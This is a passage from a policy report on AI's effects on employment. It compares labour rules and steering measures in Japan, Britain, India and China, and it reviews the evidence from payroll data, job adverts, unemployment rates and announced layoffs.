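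Companies can choose whether to use these subsidies. They suit large Japanese employers that traditionally move staff between departments rather than dismiss them, and these employers might have trained their staff without public money. Part-time, temporary and agency workers, who make up more than a third of all employees, usually get less training.

Japanese courts strike down dismissals without a good reason, and they weigh much the same factors as Korean courts when the dismissals are for economic reasons. Employers must also notify the public employment office at least a month in advance if 30 or more people will leave within a month.

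On 10 April 2026, Japan's labour ministry directed the heads of its prefectural labour bureaus to draw up plans for the year that suit local conditions, an approach that resembles the Chinese guidelines. The directive's first policy area is support for raising wages and for people in non-standard jobs. Employers in Japan compete for staff, so officials worry more about low pay than about a lack of work.

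### Britain: a new unit, a training target and an old consultation duty

The British government wants to adopt AI quickly and to find out early whom it harms. In January 2026 it set up an AI and the Future of Work Unit, which works across government departments to study AI's effects on jobs and takes advice from a panel that includes business leaders and trade unionists. The unit can warn ministers that policy needs to change, but it has no powers over companies.

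On the same day, the British government raised its training target to 10 million workers by 2030, nearly a third of the workforce, with free courses from companies such as Google and Microsoft. Some take less than 20 minutes. They may help an office worker write a better prompt, but that worker counts towards the target the same as someone who has spent months learning a new trade. Progress towards 10 million is therefore a poor measure of how well Britain is preparing for displacement.

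The law that binds employers is much older and does not mention AI. An employer that plans to dismiss at least 20 people at one establishment within 90 days must consult their representatives on how to avoid or reduce the cuts. Consultation must begin at least 30 days before the first dismissal, or 45 days if 100 or more jobs are at risk. The employer must also notify the government, and failing to do so is a crime. The two sides do not have to agree. The same is true under EU law, from which Britain took much of this system.

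Some employers used to break the consultation rules on purpose because the penalties were low enough. In 2022 the ferry company P&O dismissed almost 800 seafarers without consultation and paid them compensation. Since April 2026 a tribunal has been able to award each worker up to 180 days' pay, twice the previous maximum. For the customer-service centre, the maximum award would be about six months' wages for each of the 120 people, so a 45-day delay would cost the company far less than ignoring the law.

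### India: plans for AI jobs in a mostly informal economy

India's government sees AI as a chance to create jobs for a young population, but it also has a large technology services industry to protect. In October 2025 the government's policy think tank, NITI Aayog, estimated that employment in the industry could fall from 7.5–8 million in 2023 to 6 million by 2031 if India failed to act. It said AI could create up to 4 million new jobs within five years with the right policies, and proposed a national mission to train AI specialists and attract them to India. The estimates serve partly to justify the mission, so they may overstate the difference between the two outcomes.

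In the February 2026 budget, India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, announced a committee on education, employment and enterprise that will also study how AI affects jobs and skills. Public money still goes mainly to the technology. The IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in 2024, has a budget of 103.7 billion rupees (about 1.2 billion dollars) over five years. About 44 per cent of that is for computing power and about 9 per cent is for skills. None of these plans places a duty on companies.

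On paper, Indian labour law does more than China's guidelines. Under the Industrial Relations Code, in force since November 2025, employers must give workers 21 days' notice before introducing improved technology that is likely to lead to retrenchment. Factories, mines and plantations with at least 300 workers also need the government's permission to retrench anyone, but call centres do not. Employers owe retrenched workers 15 days' pay for each year of service. They must also pay another 15 days' wages into a reskilling fund, which passes the money to the worker within 45 days. The worker does not have to spend it on training, and the amount would not cover much training.

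These rules barely apply to most workers in India. NITI Aayog counts about 490 million informal workers, the great majority of the workforce. A woman who translates documents at home for a per-page fee, for example, may get less work when her clients start using AI. She has no employer who must warn her, no dismissal to challenge and no years of service on record, and an official survey of companies would miss her. NITI Aayog has proposed giving informal workers voice-operated AI tools in their own languages to help them find customers and prove their skills. These tools could raise the income of a plumber or a farmer, but they would help the translator less because AI already does the work she used to sell.

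## How much displacement has AI caused so far?

Governments disagree about whether AI is destroying enough jobs to justify acting before the losses are proven. In the United States and Denmark, which have the best data, researchers have found no clear effect on total employment. Young people have more trouble entering the occupations most exposed to AI, and AI is a plausible but unproven cause.

### Total employment has held up

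The most detailed American evidence comes from ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed a fixed group of ADP's client employers, which together had 3.5 to 5 million employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. It used an existing rating of exposure to language models to sort occupations into five groups.

Employment grew by about 6 per cent in the sample and about 4 per cent in the most exposed group between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. Three earlier American studies, including one from the Budget Lab at Yale, also found no widespread decline in exposed occupations. Unemployment in the United States was 4.1 per cent in October 2026, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026).

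*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) compares Danish workers who used AI chatbots with similar workers who didn't, before and after chatbots became available. It links a late-2024 survey of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, such as customer support, accounting and software development, to official records of pay and hours. By December 2024, the average effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and the study could rule out average effects larger than 2 per cent.

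AI had still changed people's work in ways that do not count as displacement. Where employers encouraged chatbot use and provided both the tools and training, 19 per cent of workers reported saving more than an hour a day. In the survey, 85 per cent of users spent the time they saved on other tasks.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The American figures look much worse for people aged 22 to 25. Between November 2022 and June 2026, their employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. This left their employment in the exposed groups 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three. The shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025.

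Roughly half of the 19 per cent is employment growth that did not occur in the exposed occupations, so the figure is not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. Among workers aged 35 to 49 in the same occupations, employment rose by about 10 per cent.

Employment can fall sharply among young workers while total employment stays flat, because young workers are a small share of the total. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, Dominski and Lee (2025) found that employment fell by about 8 per cent among American workers under 30 in exposed occupations. Since this age group makes up about a quarter of employment, the decline lowers the total by only about 2 per cent, close to their estimate for all workers.

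Employers mostly made this adjustment by hiring fewer young people. In the ADP data, the rate at which young workers left their jobs fell after 2022, and it fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Dominski and Lee found no rise in unemployment among young workers in exposed occupations. This also suggests fewer entrants rather than more dismissals, because someone who never gets a first job in accounting is not counted as an unemployed accountant.

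Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of Californian unemployment claims that also suggests more layoffs among graduates in jobs exposed to AI. In Britain, companies with high AI exposure have slowed hiring, particularly for junior posts, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people mainly hand tasks over to AI, and was flat or rising where people mainly work with it. They distinguished the two kinds of use with Anthropic's records of how people use its Claude model. The pattern fits Cai Fang's distinction between AI that replaces workers and AI that extends what they can do, but it may also reflect that some work is easier to hand over.

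Base pay changed little, even for young people in jobs exposed to AI. The payroll records leave out bonuses, overtime and shares, so they could miss some pay cuts, but they show little evidence that employers have widely lowered salaries because AI made jobs easier.

### Interest rates, remote work and education

American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared. If occupations exposed to AI were especially sensitive to borrowing costs, higher rates might explain the job losses attributed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed. Young workers' employment fell by about 18 percentage points more in the most exposed occupations, and adjusting for interest rates barely changed that gap. Excluding technology companies or computer occupations also made little difference, so the decline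 was not just a correction after technology firms hired too many people during the pandemic.

The effects of remote work are harder to separate from those of AI. Employers may hire fewer beginners when nobody is in the office to train them, and many jobs that people can do from home are also exposed to AI. In the ADP data, adjusting for remote work reduces the gap only to about 15 points. But two other researchers, Lambert and Schindler, used online career profiles and job adverts and found that remote work explained much more of the gap.

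Adjusting for education changes the result most. When the Stanford economists compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap halved to about 9 points. The pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared, in which case the lower figure is the better estimate. But AI is also especially good at the kind of knowledge universities teach, and adjusting for education would then remove part of the effect the economists were trying to measure. They cannot tell from their data which explanation is right.

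The decline also began too early for AI to explain all of it, as Frank, Sabet and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*. During the pandemic, young people's employment held up much better in exposed occupations than elsewhere, and by mid-2020 those occupations had gained about 13 points relative to others. They have since lost about 30 points. The first 13 points of that loss only reversed the pandemic gain, which was gone by November 2022. The other 17 came later, so a return to normal cannot explain them, although another lasting change might.

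The effect may also be smaller in the country as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was about 13 points in the ADP data but about 2 in a large Census Bureau survey, whose margin of error included zero. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They differ most on education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain part of the difference, but ADP's clients are also larger than the average employer and have more jobs exposed to AI. The 19 per cent figure therefore cannot be applied to young Americans in general.

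### Exposed occupations and companies that use AI

Humlum and Vestergaard found the same early-career decline in Danish occupations exposed to AI. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had not reduced early-career employment any more than other workplaces. If chatbots had caused the decline, one would expect those workplaces to have cut back more. This is the best evidence against AI as the cause of the decline up to the end of 2024.

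An American study by Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum reached the opposite conclusion. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) reports their finding that companies adopting AI began reducing early-career hiring in 2023, by 22 per cent. The two researchers identified these companies from job adverts, such as those seeking staff with AI skills. Both results could be right, because an employer that recruits such people may be rebuilding a whole department around AI, while a Danish employer that encourages chatbots may only be helping its staff write emails faster.

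The Danish comparison, like South Korea's study of start-up grants, can miss jobs lost at rival companies, which in the Danish case are those that use no AI. A company may also leave jobs unfilled because it expects AI to do the work next year.

Hiring usually falls well before employment does. If the customer-service centre stops replacing the 30 people who leave each year, its workforce shrinks by 10 per cent in the first year, but it has no openings for applicants. If one in five companies in the trade did the same, employment would be only 2 per cent lower after a year, while a fifth of the vacancies would have disappeared. A study of total employment could easily miss that drop in hiring.

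### Job adverts in China

Chinese researchers have no public equivalent of the ADP data and rely mostly on job adverts. For *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026), Chen, Fang and colleagues collected 752.6 million adverts from five recruitment platforms, covering January 2022 to June 2026. They scored the tasks in each advert from 0 to 1 by how much of the work a language model could do.

On the two largest platforms, the share of job adverts for occupations more exposed to AI fell relative to less exposed ones between the last quarter of 2023 and the first four months of 2026. If an occupation's exposure score was 0.1 higher than another's, its share typically fell by about 12 per cent relative to the other's. Accountants score about 0.49 and delivery riders about 0.15, so this average pattern implies that accountants' share fell by more than a third relative to riders'.

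A smaller share of adverts doesn't necessarily mean fewer jobs. The number of adverts in the collection rose from 30 million in 2022 to 287 million in 2025, partly because the researchers' coverage of the platforms grew. Employers also post the same vacancy more than once, and an advert does not show whether they hired anyone.

Chen and colleagues accept that an ordinary downturn could produce the same pattern. Some of the deepest declines were in sales-related work, which suffers when customers spend less. The average AI exposure of advertised work still fell when they left out property, construction, and information and software, so the property slump and the technology industry's troubles don't fully explain the fall. But a property slump also makes households poorer, which hurts shops, restaurants and their suppliers.

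Other Chinese evidence is mixed. Researchers at Peking University and the recruitment platform Zhaopin found that job adverts fell most between 2022 and 2024 in the occupations most exposed to language models, as Li (2025) reported in China Daily. Editing and translation scored 0.89 for exposure. Zhaopin's vice-president later said that openings in editing and customer service had declined while AI-related hiring had surged, according to Caixin Global's *AI Drives a Two-Way Shift in China’s Labor Market, Survey Shows* (2026).

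Programmers are an exception. Java developers had the highest score of the six occupations that Chen and colleagues followed closely, at about 0.64. Yet Caixin Global's *Recruitment Data Suggests AI Has Yet to Hurt Hiring of Coders* (2026) reports that adverts for software engineers on another platform, Boss Zhipin, rose by 10.9 per cent year on year in the first four months of 2026. Cheaper software may lead companies to order more of it, and companies that build AI products also need programmers.

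Zhang Dandan, an economist at Peking University, thinks Chinese companies are responding to AI mainly by hiring fewer beginners. Zhang said in Caixin Global's *AI Is Freezing Entry-Level Hiring More Than Cutting Jobs* (2026) that this had kept overall unemployment stable and that many people who lost their jobs quickly found others. Researchers at ShanghaiTech University also saw pressure on jobs requiring one to three years' experience but expected no general unemployment crisis in the long run, according to Yicai Global's *AI Restructures China's Labor Market, but Job Disappearance Is False Proposition*. Their view fits the American payroll data, but nobody has yet shown the same pattern with Chinese employment records, though the survey planned in the guidelines could help.

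### China's youth unemployment rate

China's youth unemployment rate covers urban 16- to 24-year-olds who are not students and are looking for work. It reached 18.9 per cent in August 2026, matching the highest figure since the statistics bureau adopted its current method (Cheng, 2026, *China’s Youth Unemployment Hits Record High*). When the State Council published the guidelines in October, the latest figure was September's 18 per cent, according to Now Finance's *【中國經濟】9月城鎮16至24歲失業率降至18%* (2026). TMTPost's *国家统计局发布2026年10月份分年龄组失业率数据* (2026) reported the October rate in November.

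| Urban unemployment in 2026, per cent | July | August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 16–24, excluding students | 17.9 | 18.9 | 18.0 | 17.2 |
| Ages 25–29, excluding students | 7.2 | 7.5 | 7.4 | 7.3 |
| Ages 30–59, excluding students | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| All ages | 5.2 | 5.3 | 5.2 | 5.1 |

The difference between age groups looks like the effect of a hiring freeze, because established workers keep their jobs and newcomers cannot find any. But a weak economy has the same effect, since companies usually stop hiring before they dismiss people. Youth unemployment also peaks every August, when new graduates start looking for work. Wu (2026), in *China’s youth unemployment rate edges down in May as economic strains persist*, blamed wars abroad and geopolitical conflict for making the search harder. China also had a record number of graduates this year and a long property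 slump.

Changes in youth unemployment over time give little support to the idea that AI is its main cause. The rate was 18.9 per cent in both August 2025 and August 2026, although AI became much more capable in between. The average rate for all ages in the first ten months of 2026 was 5.2 per cent, also unchanged from a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *China's job market remains stable, urban unemployment rate continues to fall* (2026). AI may still have pushed youth unemployment up while something else pulled it down, but the rate alone cannot show this.

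The figure can also miss displacement. It excludes graduates who give up looking for work or return to university, and it counts those who deliver meals after failing to find an office job as employed. Caixin Global's *China's AI Hiring Boom Belies a Struggling Job Market* (2026) reports that an employee of a leading university's careers office said in spring 2026 that hiring and average starting pay were both worse than in the previous two years. This is one person's account, but an unemployment rate would not capture a fall in pay.

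### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

The American firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that employers announce and records their stated reasons. Employers blamed AI for 142,393 cuts between January and November 2026, or 21 per cent of the total, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). That was 160 per cent more than a year earlier. The United States has about 160 million jobs, so the cuts blamed on AI come to less than one job in a thousand.

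Blumenfeld (2026) reported in *Challenger Report* that announced cuts for all reasons fell by 41 per cent over the same period, to 692,510. More than half of the fall came from government, which had announced huge cuts in 2025, while announced cuts in technology rose by 16 per cent. The overall fall therefore does not necessarily mean that employers are simply attributing to AI the kinds of layoffs they used to explain in other ways.

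The monthly figures are erratic. Employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI in November, more than 16 times as many as in October. The technology did not improve that much in a month, so a few large announcements probably account for most of the jump. Some companies were also announcing plans for years ahead. In November, Procter & Gamble said it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030, partly by automating more of the work. Such a company may change its plan, or reach its target by not replacing people who leave.

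Employers may exaggerate or conceal AI's role in layoffs, and hardly any named automation on New York's layoff notices. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) contrasted layoffs attributed to AI with labour market data and reported advice that employers should name the work AI will change. Doing so would make their claims easier to check. Even if employers gave accurate reasons, layoff figures would leave out hiring freezes, which seem to be the more common response to AI.

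Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said that consumer-goods makers and insurers, as well as technology companies, were now citing AI for job cuts. This change since the summer looks important because, if the manufacturers and insurers carry out their planned cuts, the losses will spread to older workers in ordinary office and factory jobs, whom the payroll studies have so far found largely unaffected.

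### How far AI has advanced since the studies

The Danish data end in December 2024, when workers mostly used AI as a chatbot that answered one request at a time. The best models at that time could complete software tasks that took a skilled person less than an hour. By late 2026 they often completed tasks that would take that person a day or more, and companies were using them as agents. The Danish result therefore provides good evidence about chatbots but little about agents that handle a customer's whole request.

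The American payroll data run to June 2026 and the Chinese comparison of job adverts runs to April, so both cover the early spread of AI agents. But the length of task that models can complete has been doubling in less than five months, so even these studies reflect the effects of considerably weaker systems than companies can buy now.

Better AI does not immediately lead to job losses. Between 2023 and 2024, the best score on a test of software engineering rose from 4.4 to 71.7 per cent, yet Danish workers' pay and hours did not change. Companies need time to connect a new system to their records, test it and change how people work. Because of this lag, neither the growth in AI's abilities nor current employment figures are a reliable guide to how today's AI will affect employment.

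### Which policies the evidence favours

The figures for total employment show no large overall loss of jobs yet, which supports the Trump administration's preference for measuring AI's effects before acting. Slowing AI across the board would have immediate disadvantages, with no large loss yet to prevent. The figures also give little support to a programme designed for mass unemployment, such as a universal basic income, unless one expects job losses to grow.

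The figures for young workers are a better argument for acting now, but mostly through measures other than dismissal law, which does not help applicants. If AI is the cause, governments could subsidise first jobs, pay for training inside companies or, as China proposes, try to influence how companies use AI before they stop recruiting. If the main cause is remote work or poor schooling, influencing how companies use AI would not help much, but subsidised first jobs with proper supervision might still help.

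If employers' announcements are accurate, they support the European approach, because consultation and social plans can help when companies cut existing jobs. But the announcements are too unreliable to show how many people need that help, which is a good reason to want the kind of reporting that Hawley and Warner propose.

More than a sixth of China's young urban workers and jobseekers are unemployed, which gives China a stronger motive to act early than the United States has. But China has weaker evidence that AI is responsible. Beijing can therefore justify measures that help young people whatever the cause of their unemployment, such as support for employers that hire graduates, more easily than it can justify slowing down particular AI projects.

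## Can governments steer how companies adopt AI?

Slowing particular AI projects can protect jobs only if officials have a way to do it. Farquharson (2026) wrote in *China's AI Jobs Problem* that no body as senior as the State Council had called so clearly for slower adoption before, although overall policy still strongly favoured spreading AI. Chinese officials have delayed a few large, visible projects, but there is much less evidence that they can influence a company that buys AI software for its offices.

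### How Tiantai county assesses projects

In Tiantai, the Zhejiang county that had assessed 13 major projects by the end of November 2025, the developer first submits a self-assessment. The county's labour officials then do their own, and invite outside experts and other departments to review the case if necessary. They look at the number of jobs, how stable the work is likely to be, what it pays and how well workers are protected.

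The Beijing News described two of the projects. One, which would connect more sensors and devices to the internet, needed specialists in AI data modelling, whom the developer would have had to recruit from elsewhere. Labour officials learned of the shortage early through the assessment and looked for ways to train people.

The other project was a virtual power plant, a platform that coordinates many small producers and users of electricity so that they work like one power station. Officials put it on hold after the assessment, partly because it would create too few local jobs. But they also found that it would be difficult to register a company for the project in Tiantai, and a company registered elsewhere may pay much of its tax elsewhere. The shortage of jobs alone might not have stopped the project.

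These assessments mainly test how many jobs a project will bring to the county. Tiantai did not design them to deal with displacement by AI, and they can be misleading for AI projects. Suppose a company wants to hire 50 engineers in Tiantai to develop customer-service software that will replace 500 people in other provinces. The project would look good for Tiantai, whose officials lack the data to count the 500 and have little reason to try. The virtual power plant, by contrast, may have created few jobs without threatening many.

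Other local governments have asked for the same kind of estimate. In July 2023 Chongqing's city government told its departments to assess how major plans, policies and projects would affect the capacity to absorb workers. In both places the assessment is meant to come before a project starts, whereas South Korea usually assesses its policies later.

### Jiangsu's minimum share of human labour

Jiangsu, a rich manufacturing province north of Shanghai, went further in September 2026. Its government said in its employment measures that it would explore a "reasonable" minimum share of human participation in labour-intensive industries and an unemployment buffer period. It has not announced a figure for the minimum share. When Xinhua Daily, the province's Party newspaper, summarised the 19 measures in October, it left out both ideas and focused on training, graduates and job services.

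A minimum share would be the most direct limit on displacement that any Chinese government has proposed, but officials would first have to decide what to measure. Suppose people had to answer at least 70 per cent of calls at the customer-service centre. If every call took the same amount of work, the company could move only 90 jobs to AI agents instead of 120. But the company could save far more labour within the rule by giving the AI the long calls and leaving people with the short ones. Counting staff would not work either, because one AI system can handle any number of calls, so there would be no total headcount from which to calculate the human share.

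Companies could also leave. If Jiangsu set a strict minimum and neighbouring Anhui did not, a garment maker could build its next automated factory in Anhui. Jiangsu would keep the existing jobs for a while, but the new ones, including those for technicians who maintain the machines, would go to Anhui.

Jiangsu's monitoring plans are more practical. The September measures call for wider use of data on industrial electricity and wage payments, which can show changes earlier than employment surveys. If a factory's electricity use rises while its wage bill falls, it may be automating. Jiangsu's employment plan for 2026–2030, dated 22 November, adds data on job adverts and bank lending, a network of observation points and a system for responding to mass layoffs.

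Electricity data will be of little use for tracking AI in offices. When AI agents take over calls, a data centre uses most of the extra electricity, and it may be in another province. Wage records are more useful because they show a shrinking payroll whether the company dismisses people or stops replacing them. They do not show why the payroll shrank, so someone would still have to ask the company whether it had bought AI or lost a customer.

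The November plan may also give assessments more force. Jiangsu will consider effects on employment in its social-stability risk assessments, which officials already use to judge whether a project could provoke protests. Under national rules from 2012, the central planning agency does not approve major investment projects with a medium or high risk of unrest. The October guidelines do not provide for an assessment to stop a project, but one in Jiangsu could do so if the province applied a similar standard to job losses.

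### Subsidies for machines and for keeping staff

Local governments can also influence companies with money, and much of it currently encourages automation. In the same month as its employment measures, Jiangsu announced support for factories that upgrade their technology, and Xinhua Daily reported no requirement that recipients keep their workers. Support for employers that keep or hire people comes mainly from unemployment insurance, according to a July report by Xinhua, the national news agency. Jiangsu also arranges bank loans for smaller employers, with lower interest rates for those that do well at keeping staff, according to the Yangtze Evening Post.

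| Support | Maximum | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Major factory upgrade (Jiangsu) | 15 million yuan per company | An investment in new technology |
| Industrial AI model (Jiangsu) | 20 million yuan per project | A model for use in manufacturing |
| Employment loan (Jiangsu) | 50 million yuan, which the company must repay | At least three employees |
| Insurance rebate (national) | 60 per cent of the previous year's unemployment contributions, or 30 per cent for large companies | Few or no layoffs in the previous year |
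| Hiring subsidy (national) | 1,500 yuan per person | A recent graduate or a registered unemployed person aged 16 to 24 |

Provinces define "few layoffs" for the rebate. In Jiangxi the limit is 5.5 per cent of staff, or 20 per cent for companies with up to 30 insured employees, 凤凰网 reported in August. A company with 300 employees could dismiss 16 people and still qualify.

The rebate is too small to prevent a large job cut. If the 300 people at the customer-service centre earn 6,000 yuan a month and unemployment contributions are 1 per cent of wages, the company can get back at most about 130,000 yuan a year. Moving 120 jobs to AI agents would save 720,000 yuan in wages every month, so the company would recover the lost rebate in less than a week, before the cost of the AI system.

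But the same money could matter when AI is only slightly cheaper than people, which is the kind of replacement that the researcher Wei Qijia wanted to restrain. If the AI system costs 95 per cent of the wages it replaces, the company saves only 432,000 yuan a year. Losing the rebate and paying half a percentage point more on a loan of 20 million yuan, which is another 100,000 yuan a year, would take more than half of the first year's saving. The company might then delay the replacement, perhaps by a few months, until AI became cheaper.

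Jiangsu could have more influence by attaching conditions to its larger grants, as Singapore does when it funds new technology only if workers' pay or prospects improve. A factory that wants 15 million yuan for new equipment might agree to retrain its staff. The province would need to set such conditions carefully. An upgrade can also save jobs by keeping a factory in business, and a company that finds the conditions too strict may invest elsewhere.

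### State-owned companies and informal pressure

The state can instruct companies it owns without changing the law. Jiangsu plans to steadily raise the share of university graduates among recruits at its state-owned companies, which could offset some of the hiring freezes elsewhere. However, private companies provide more than 80 per cent of urban jobs by the usual official estimate. A state-owned company that keeps workers it does not need also passes the cost on to its customers or the public budget.

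Officials can also pressure private companies. Scanlon wrote that after the 2024 protests over driverless taxis in Wuhan, the authorities delayed Baidu's expansion into other cities and its approvals for more vehicles. An industry representative told Scanlon in November 2025 that Meituan, China's largest food-delivery platform, had limited its use of autonomous delivery vehicles because the government wanted to protect Meituan's millions of couriers. This is one unnamed person's account, and the company may also have had technical or financial reasons.

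Both cases involve vehicles on public roads, where companies need permits and the machines are far more visible than hiring freezes in offices. Taxi drivers and couriers also have a common employer or rival to complain about.

Governments can apply informal pressure quickly, but companies find it hard to predict or challenge. A company that receives a phone call instead of a written decision has nothing to appeal. Pressure not to announce layoffs may also lead employers to let contracts expire quietly, which avoids public anger without saving any jobs.

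The central government could have chosen a firmer rule. In May, Li (2026) reported in *China calls for worker retraining as AI reshapes economy* that China would require companies to provide retraining when they introduced AI, although the article also used the word "push". The October guidelines only encourage companies to provide such help.

### Why local officials may prefer investment to jobs

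A new factory quickly gives local officials results to report. Construction adds to investment and output, and the completed factory may pay taxes for years. Job losses from automation come later, and some fall on migrant workers who then go home to another province. An official who turns away an automated factory immediately loses the investment and output, and the same jobs may still be lost if a neighbouring county accepts the project.

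In Linhai, a city in the same prefecture as Tiantai, the local government had 313 construction projects on its list for 2026. By the end of August, 38 were complete and 238 were on schedule, according to Taizhou Daily. In October the newspaper reported the percentage of work completed at individual sites, including on the ceilings of a Hilton hotel, and described every project as a source of growth. Construction creates jobs, and 2,000 people worked through the October holiday in Linhai. But the progress figures measure how fast projects advance, so an official who delays one to protect workers will look less successful.

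Officials also have targets for AI adoption. Xinhua Daily reported in June that Jiangsu's government wants about 5,000 advanced smart factories to use AI in at least 20 per cent of the possible applications by 2027, and about 100 leading ones to use it in at least 50 per cent. A factory can reach these levels by using AI for safety checks or product design, which doesn't necessarily replace workers. But the targets still give officials an incentive to increase AI use regardless of its effect on jobs.

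Employment targets do little to correct this because the main one, for "new urban jobs", does not account for layoffs. Officials count everyone who starts work in towns and cities and subtract only people who leave through retirement, death or similar causes. A clerk who loses a job to AI and then becomes a courier can therefore add one to the total. In 2024 China reported 12.56 million new urban jobs, while the number of people working in towns and cities rose by only about 3.1 million.

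A local government can meet its target for new urban jobs even while many people are losing theirs. China created 12.67 million new urban jobs in 2025 against a target of 12 million, China Daily reported. Jiangsu had added almost 1.22 million by the end of October 2026, already enough to meet its annual target, according to China Organisation and Personnel News. Neither figure shows how many old jobs disappeared or whether the new ones paid as well.

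Local leaders have a strong reason to prevent unrest, and Jiangsu's November plan says economic departments must share responsibility for employment in the industries they manage. It also calls for caution over policies that would clearly reduce employment. The plan could change officials' priorities if their superiors judge them by it.

### Software that needs no approval

China's rules on approving and registering company investments cover fixed assets, such as factories and heavy equipment. A company that subscribes to AI agents needs no land, building permit or state loan, and it can add agents from one month to the next. Officials may learn of the change only when the company's payroll shrinks.

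The state therefore has the least control over AI adoption in the occupations where the evidence of displacement is strongest, such as customer service, accounting and translation. It has more control over factories and driverless vehicles. Requiring approval for every software subscription would extend its control to these occupations, but officials would have to examine millions of ordinary purchases, most of which threaten nobody's job. Companies could also use AI without telling them.

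Regulating the small number of companies that sell AI systems would be easier. Beijing could, for instance, make them report which customers use their agents to replace staff. But the same system may help employees at one company and replace them at another, and the supplier often cannot tell which. German works councils avoid part of this problem because they negotiate inside the company that uses the system, where people know what it will do.

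### AI policy, labour costs and automation in Chinese companies

Economists studying how government policy affects employment at Chinese companies have mostly looked at policies that promote AI. In *The impact of artificial intelligence policy on employment*, Wang and Hu (2024) followed companies listed on mainland China's stock exchanges from 2009 to 2024. They compared employment changes at companies affected by AI policies with changes at other companies (a difference-in-differences analysis). The policies raised employment at companies in AI-related industries but had no significant effect in other industries.

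The increase was larger at companies that spent a smaller share of their money on research, had fewer highly educated employees or paid higher average salaries. This may be because companies with little expertise of their own benefited more from government help, but that explanation does not fit the salary result well.

The study supports the first part of Beijing's plan, which is to create jobs in the AI industry. It is much weaker evidence that officials can persuade an insurer or a call centre to keep people whose work AI can do. Because the study sampled listed companies, it would miss any jobs a policy destroyed at small suppliers or customers. Its data also end in 2024 and cover very little of the period in which companies have used AI agents.

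*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Li, Li and Guo, 2024) examined companies' use of AI, not government policy. Among Chinese listed companies from 2012 to 2021, those that used AI had more employees, apparently because AI raised sales and made finance easier to obtain. The link was stronger at private companies than at state-owned ones. This is evidence against assuming that protecting a company's staff requires restricting its use of AI, and it fits Cai Fang's argument that companies can raise productivity by selling more. But growing companies have more money to spend on AI, so growth may have led to AI use rather than the reverse. The companies that used AI may also have taken sales from rivals, and the data end before ChatGPT's release.

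Research on wages and robots suggests that steering can backfire if it makes workers more expensive to employ. In a 2021 study of Chinese manufacturers, the economist Haichao Fan and two co-authors used companies' robot imports to identify which were automating. They found that increases in the local minimum wage made companies more likely to adopt robots. Higher wages may make it worthwhile to buy machines that previously cost more than they saved.

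The finding concerns robots and minimum wages, so it does not show how companies respond to rules on AI. A sudden rise in severance costs may have a different effect from a rise in monthly pay. Import data also leave out Chinese-made robots, which have since become much more common. But the logic applies to any rule that makes employing people more expensive. Court rulings that force employers to pay double severance may protect current staff while leading new companies to use AI from the start. Cai's proposal to move gradually from minimum wages to living wages could also speed up the replacement of workers that Cai wants to limit, unless the state paid part of the cost.

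Cheaper labour should have the opposite effect. In 2025 the government reduced employers' unemployment insurance contributions by 187.2 billion yuan, China Daily reported. That is roughly 750 yuan for each insured worker, or about 1 per cent of the annual pay of someone who earns 6,000 yuan a month. The saving may sway an undecided employer but will hardly matter to one that can halve its costs with AI.

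### Slowing AI without stopping it

Supporters of steering can accept most of these limits if, like the economist Zhang Jie, they care mainly about the speed of the change. According to Geopolitechs, experts affiliated with the labour ministry think that new jobs linked to AI could be at least as numerous as the jobs it displaces, and that the main problem is timing. If they are right, even a delay of two or three years could spare many workers a long period of unemployment.

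China's existing powers suit this more modest aim. A city can license driverless taxis in small batches and check how drivers' incomes change before licensing more. This approach relies less on forecasts, the weak point of Tiantai's method, and the city can speed up licensing again if drivers find other work.

The approach works best when competitors have to slow down too. Every taxi company in Wuhan needs the city's permission, and foreign companies can't provide taxi rides there from abroad. But if a customer-service centre spreads its 120 job cuts over four years while a rival makes the same change in one, the rival can charge less and win the centre's contracts. The centre may then have to dismiss people anyway, possibly more than 120. A national rule could bind both companies but not foreign competitors, which matters most to exporters.

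Delay also becomes harder to plan as AI improves. A company that agrees to move 120 jobs over four years may find after one year that AI can do much of the other 180 employees' work too. Officials would then have to renegotiate the schedule or let the company go faster, and the workers who expected to stay would have had no warning.

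## Do advance notice and retraining help displaced workers?

Slowing AI down helps only those workers who can use the extra time to find other work. Most governments try to help displaced workers with advance notice and retraining, whether or not they also try to influence how companies use AI. The evidence for notice is fairly good, although the best study covers older office workers in Sweden. The evidence on retraining is mixed. In American trials, courses designed for a particular industry raised earnings, but training under the main federal programme showed no clear gain.

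### Swedish workers just below and above 55

Swedish employers must give dismissed workers at least one month's written notice, rising with length of service to six months after ten years. Many collective agreements for office staff in private companies add six months for people over 55 with ten years' service, so one worker can get a year's notice while a colleague a few months younger gets six months.

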